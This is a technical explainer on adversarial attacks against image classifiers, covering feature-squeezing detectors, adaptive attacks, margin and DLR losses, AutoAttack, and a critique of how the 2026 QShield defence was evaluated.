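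They took 100 images from each dataset and tuned the attacks to produce high-confidence examples, but no attack took the filters into account. The table gives the percentage of successful examples that the best combination of filters flagged. For the Carlini–Wagner attacks, the first figure is for examples targeting the next class in numerical order, and the second is for examples targeting the class the network considered least likely.

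| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100 | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 97.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner L-infinity | 100, 100 | 98.1, 100 | 97.9, 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 91.5, 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 91.1, 93.8 | 98.1, 100 | 98.2, 100 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 79% of the fast gradient sign examples and 45% of the iterated ones, but none of the Carlini–Wagner L2 examples. Anyone who treated the Carlini–Wagner attack as the hardest test would have thought the detector almost perfect.

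The size of the change doesn't explain this. The iterated attack's examples had a mean L2 distortion of 0.368 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.358 for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and 0.527 for the L-infinity attack, both targeting the least likely class.

A likelier reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack stops increasing the target class's lead once it reaches κ, then moves the image back towards the original. Its examples are as close to the original as it can make them, so a slight disturbance can undo them. The iterated attack keeps raising the loss for a fixed number of steps, and any wrong class counts as a success. A 2 × 2 median filter alone restored the correct label for 83% to 88% of the Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, but for only 56% of the iterated attack's.

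### Adapting the attack to the filters

The one-bit filter is easy to fool when it is the only defence. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey, but the filter can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants.

The filter also failed to raise accuracy above 0% against the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on MNIST. For the next-class target, that attack changed 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37. Because the filter's output depends only on which side of 0.5 each pixel is on, an attacker could move each changed pixel back to just past 0.5 and get the same filtered image. No pixel would then differ from its original by more than about 0.5, so the mean L2 distortion would be at most about 0.5 × √37, or 3.0. The L2 attack needed 2.87 with no filter, so the one-bit filter alone adds very little protection under L2.

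The full detector is harder to evade, because the network's predictions for the original and filtered images must not differ by more than the threshold. If the target class has a probability of 1 before filtering and q afterwards, the detector's score is 2(1 − q).

| Dataset | Threshold | Lowest q that passes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 0.9986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 0.39 |

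On MNIST, the target's logit must lead by about 6.5 after filtering if only two classes matter. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the target doesn't have to be the top class after filtering. The thresholds are so high on these two datasets because the filters also disturb ordinary images. For instance, the 2 × 2 median filter lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.84% to 89.29%.

One way to adapt the attack is to treat the filtered copies like the random networks in the attack on dropout and add up their margin losses:

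minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·(f(x′) + Σₖ f(sₖ(x′)))

An attacker can backpropagate through a median filter, because the gradient passes to whichever pixel supplied the median. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a substitute gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) gives a method in which the attacker applies the real rounding when computing the prediction but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient.

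Rounding can also help the attacker. With five bits, neighbouring levels are 0.032 apart. Raising a pixel from 0.400 to 0.402 has no effect after rounding, but raising it to 0.410 moves the rounded value up one level, so the filter roughly triples the change.

Xu and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee an adaptive attacker will fail, though they expect the filters to make the task considerably harder. Carlini and Wagner challenged MagNet in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017) attacked several combined defences, including feature squeezing, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Attacks based on EAD followed in 2018 against both MagNet and feature squeezing.

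### When the published attack is enough

Whether the attack needs rebuilding depends on what the defence adds to the network.

| What the defence adds | Example | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Defensive distillation | None |
| An extra class | Grosse and colleagues' detector | None |
| A second network or a test | Density detector | Add its output to the loss |
| A step without a useful gradient | Bit-depth reduction | Substitute another gradient for that step |
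| Randomness | Dropout detector | Combine the loss over many random draws |

*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences and, as Azimi, Prakash and colleagues recount in *QShield* (2026), overcame seven of them with adapted attacks.

Even when a defence leaves the gradients intact, an attack may need a different loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), for example, projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded far more often with a loss on the logits than with cross-entropy.

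### The margin loss in a fixed-budget attack

Under L-infinity, with a limit of ε, each step of PGD is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α·sign(∇L(x′)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the image back within the limit. To use the logit margin, the attacker sets

L(x′) = max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} − Z(x′)ᵧ

where y is the correct class, and tries to make L positive. This is the Carlini–Wagner loss turned into an untargeted one, without the floor at −κ. The floor is no longer necessary, because the attack has no distance term to satisfy once it has succeeded.

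Without a distance term, the attack also has no trade-off constant to search for, so a run of 100 steps takes only about 200 queries. But the tester learns only whether the attack found an adversarial example within ε, not how close the nearest one is.

The sign in the formula also removes the size of the gradient. If a defence multiplies all logits by 100, the margin's gradient becomes 100 times larger, but PGD takes the same steps. Cross-entropy doesn't have this advantage, because multiplying the logits also saturates the softmax.

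### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein's 2020 study of reliable evaluation introduced a version of the margin that doesn't depend on scale, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎, Z₍₃₎ and so on, it is

DLR = −(Zᵧ − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the usual margin, and the denominator is the spread of the top three logits. Multiplying all logits by the same number scales both by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. Adding a constant to every logit does not change it either.

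Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 7 and 4. The table compares the losses before and after multiplying all three logits by 100. One of these losses is the probability margin, the highest wrong class's probability minus the correct class's.

| Loss | Logits 10, 7, 4 | Logits 1000, 700, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −3 | −300 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.051 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
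| Probability margin | −0.903 | −1 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the larger logits reduce the gradients of cross-entropy and the probability margin to exactly zero. The logit margin and DLR still have usable gradients.

An attack can raise DLR without bringing any wrong class closer to winning, a drawback the plain margin lacks. In the example, lowering the third logit from 4 to 1 raises DLR from −0.5 to −0.33, although the correct class still leads by 3. At the starting point, a small reduction in the third logit raises DLR exactly as much as the same reduction in the correct class's logit. Since PGD with sign steps is already unaffected by the scale of the margin, dividing by the spread may do more harm than good on ordinary networks.

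A targeted version uses a different denominator:

DLRₜ = −(Zᵧ − Zₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎))

The change prevents the loss from becoming constant. If the target were the third class in the example, the untargeted denominator would make the ratio −6/6 = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits did not change. The attack would then have no gradient to follow. If a fourth class has a logit of 2, the targeted formula gives a ratio of −6/7, and this ratio varies with the logits.

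### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein's 2020 study, combines four attacks and is the usual standard for robustness tests. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, describe the order in which it runs them:

1. APGD with cross-entropy.
2. Targeted APGD with DLRₜ, aimed in turn at the wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, which looks for the closest adversarial example by repeatedly approximating the class boundaries as flat.
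4. Square, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's outputs.

Each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust if all four fail.

Melis and colleagues ran the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, to see how much each attack contributes. The table gives cumulative results for an adversarially trained network and for one whose defence obscures its gradients. Query counts are averages per image.

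| Attacks run so far | Trained network: success | Queries | Obscured gradients: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD, DLRₜ | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square more than quadrupled the number of queries without fooling it on any more images. Melis and colleagues therefore question whether the two attacks are worth running on such networks. But a tester often doesn't know in advance whether a new defence obscures its gradients. On the second network, leaving out Square would have made 24.4% of the images look robust instead of 13.5%.

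These results don't show how much of targeted APGD's gain comes from its loss, because the attack also tries many target classes, while the first attack makes a single untargeted attempt.

### The four losses on the same networks

A fairer comparison changes only the loss and keeps the rest of the attack fixed. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 100 steps of PGD with each of four losses on 29 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The table gives the mean accuracy under attack for each loss, calculated from their results for the individual networks. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

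| Dataset | Networks | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 54.3 |

The logit margin did about as well as DLR on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on the other datasets. It also beat cross-entropy on average, but one network accounts for most of its lead on ImageNet. Without that network, the ImageNet averages are 55.2% for the logit margin, 55.6% for cross-entropy and 55.8% for DLR, where lower is better.

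The probability margin did best, which is surprising because it is the untargeted form of f2, one of the weakest functions in the 2016 comparison. The changing size of f2's gradient made it hard to find a suitable c in the Carlini–Wagner attack, but PGD has no c, and the gradient's size doesn't affect the sign step unless the gradient rounds to zero. An untargeted attack also has no particular class to reach, so no steps are wasted moving towards the wrong one.

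Xie and colleagues show how the probability margin relates to cross-entropy. With pᵧ for the correct class's probability and pₘ for the highest wrong class's, its gradient is

∇(pₘ − pᵧ) = pᵧ·∇(−log pᵧ) + pₘ·∇(log pₘ)

The first gradient on the right lowers the correct class's probability, and the second raises the leading wrong class's probability. Adding them with equal weights gives the gradient of the logit margin. The probability margin weights them by pᵧ and pₘ instead. When pᵧ is 0.95 and pₘ is 0.05, the probability margin behaves almost like untargeted cross-entropy, which can explore several wrong classes. When pᵧ and pₘ are equal, its gradient points in the same direction as the logit margin's.

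Xie and colleagues' complete method, the Probability Margin Attack, begins with 25 steps that only raise pₘ or only lower pᵧ, then uses the full loss. It took 3% of AutoAttack's running time and came within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's result on every network. They claim to beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but their figures show that they beat it on two and tied on the third.

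Adding a targeted APGD attack gave accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, in a quarter of the time. A combination of 17 attacks lowered one network's accuracy from 68.06% under AutoAttack to 67.07%. AutoAttack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness, although a fairly close one for these networks.

All 29 networks were adversarially trained, so the comparison doesn't cover defences that inflate the logits. The example with logits of 1000, 700 and 400 suggests that the probability margin could fail against such defences. For an unfamiliar defence, a tester should also test with the logit margin or DLR.

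### Starting with cross-entropy

Another study found that cross-entropy is more useful at the start of an attack than later. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines cross-entropy with DLR. Its Variant A uses cross-entropy when APGD computes its initial gradient and untargeted DLR after that. Variant A+ also spends the first few DLR steps pushing each image away from its tenth most likely class. Variant B reverses the order of the two losses.

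The table shows the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks with the same architecture under attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The last row shows the targeted attack, which takes much longer because it tries several classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy only | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 |
| APGD, DLR only | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 |
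| Variant B | 69.55 | 43.01 | 36.45 |
| Variant A | 67.67 | 39.00 | 31.44 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 38.94 | 31.40 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29 | 38.81 | 31.28 |

Variant A+ came within 0.7 percentage points of the targeted attack on all 12 networks in the study. On the eight networks tested with a single restart, it took between an eighth and a fifth as long as the targeted attack. On the other four, where the untargeted attacks had five restarts, it took more than half as long.

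Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR fits the results for the probability margin, which also starts out close to cross-entropy and turns into a margin near the boundary. Still, changing the loss for only the initial gradient lowers accuracy by as much as a full point on TinyImageNet, which is surprising. Part of the gain may come from the step size. APGD halves its step when the loss stops improving, and cross-entropy has a different scale from DLR. If the code compares later DLR values with the initial cross-entropy value, the switch would also change when the step shrinks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't test this separately.

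They recommend replacing untargeted DLR in AutoAttack with one of their variants, but the standard sequence that Melis and colleagues describe has no untargeted DLR attack. The choice of untargeted attack also makes little difference if a tester runs the targeted attack too. On the CIFAR-10 network, combining any of the untargeted attacks with targeted APGD gave an accuracy between 67.25% and 67.31%. The new variants are therefore most useful when the targeted attack would take too long.

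### How a 2026 defence was tested

Some new defences are still tested only with standard attacks. QShield combines an ordinary convolutional network with a simulated quantum circuit, and a small third network weights their predictions. Azimi and colleagues write that defences need rigorous testing with adaptive attacks, but they tested QShield with eight standard attacks from two libraries and designed none specifically for it.

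Their Carlini–Wagner attack was also very short. It ran five iterations for each of eight or ten values of c, so at most 50 per image. Even the sample script for the original code allows 9,000. The library's version can try several step lengths in each iteration, so the gap in computation is somewhat smaller than the gap in iterations. APGD ran for ten steps and used cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool each fooled the ordinary convolutional network on more than 96% of the images it had classified correctly, but fooled the QShield networks on only 67% to 77%. On MNIST, one version of QShield reduced the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate by 89% relative to the ordinary network. Azimi and colleagues present these reductions as improved robustness.

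A lower success rate is poor evidence of robustness here, because the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack has no limit on the size of the change. Given enough iterations, it should be able to turn almost any image into one that the network assigns to another class. A failure therefore reflects an unsuccessful search, and stopping at 50 iterations is a likely reason. Azimi and colleagues report only success rates and running times. To show that QShield had moved adversarial examples further from the original images, they would have needed to run the attack until it succeeded and report the distortion.

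With up to 50 steps, DeepFool fooled the QShield networks on 88% to 93% of the correctly classified images in a set of medical scans. This makes it more likely that the Carlini–Wagner attack stopped too early.

The fixed-budget tests don't have this problem, but their limits were small. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 that Melis and colleagues used. Even at that limit, QShield reduced PGD's success rate by only 11% relative to the ordinary network. QShield did much better against Square, which succeeded on about 1% to 3% of images, compared with 19% to 31% for the classical networks. Hidden gradients are a harder way to explain that result, because Square doesn't use gradients, but the attack had only 500 queries per image.

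Azimi and colleagues also count the time an attack takes as a layer of protection. Generating a Carlini–Wagner example for CIFAR-10 took about 0.25 seconds on the ordinary network and up to 5.7 seconds on QShield. But they acknowledge that most of the extra time comes from simulating the quantum circuit on a conventional computer. A few seconds per image would also hardly stop an attacker.

An adaptive test could start with the step that combines the two predictions. QShield replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum before taking their logarithm, which removes their gradient. An attacker with white-box access could avoid this by applying the margin loss to the convolutional network's logits, then adding a term for the circuit. QShield also standardises its features across each batch of images, so a prediction can depend on the other images in it. The attacker would have to keep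 the batch fixed or average over several batches.

The transfer test that Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2016 would be even simpler. It would use adversarial examples generated on the ordinary convolutional network.
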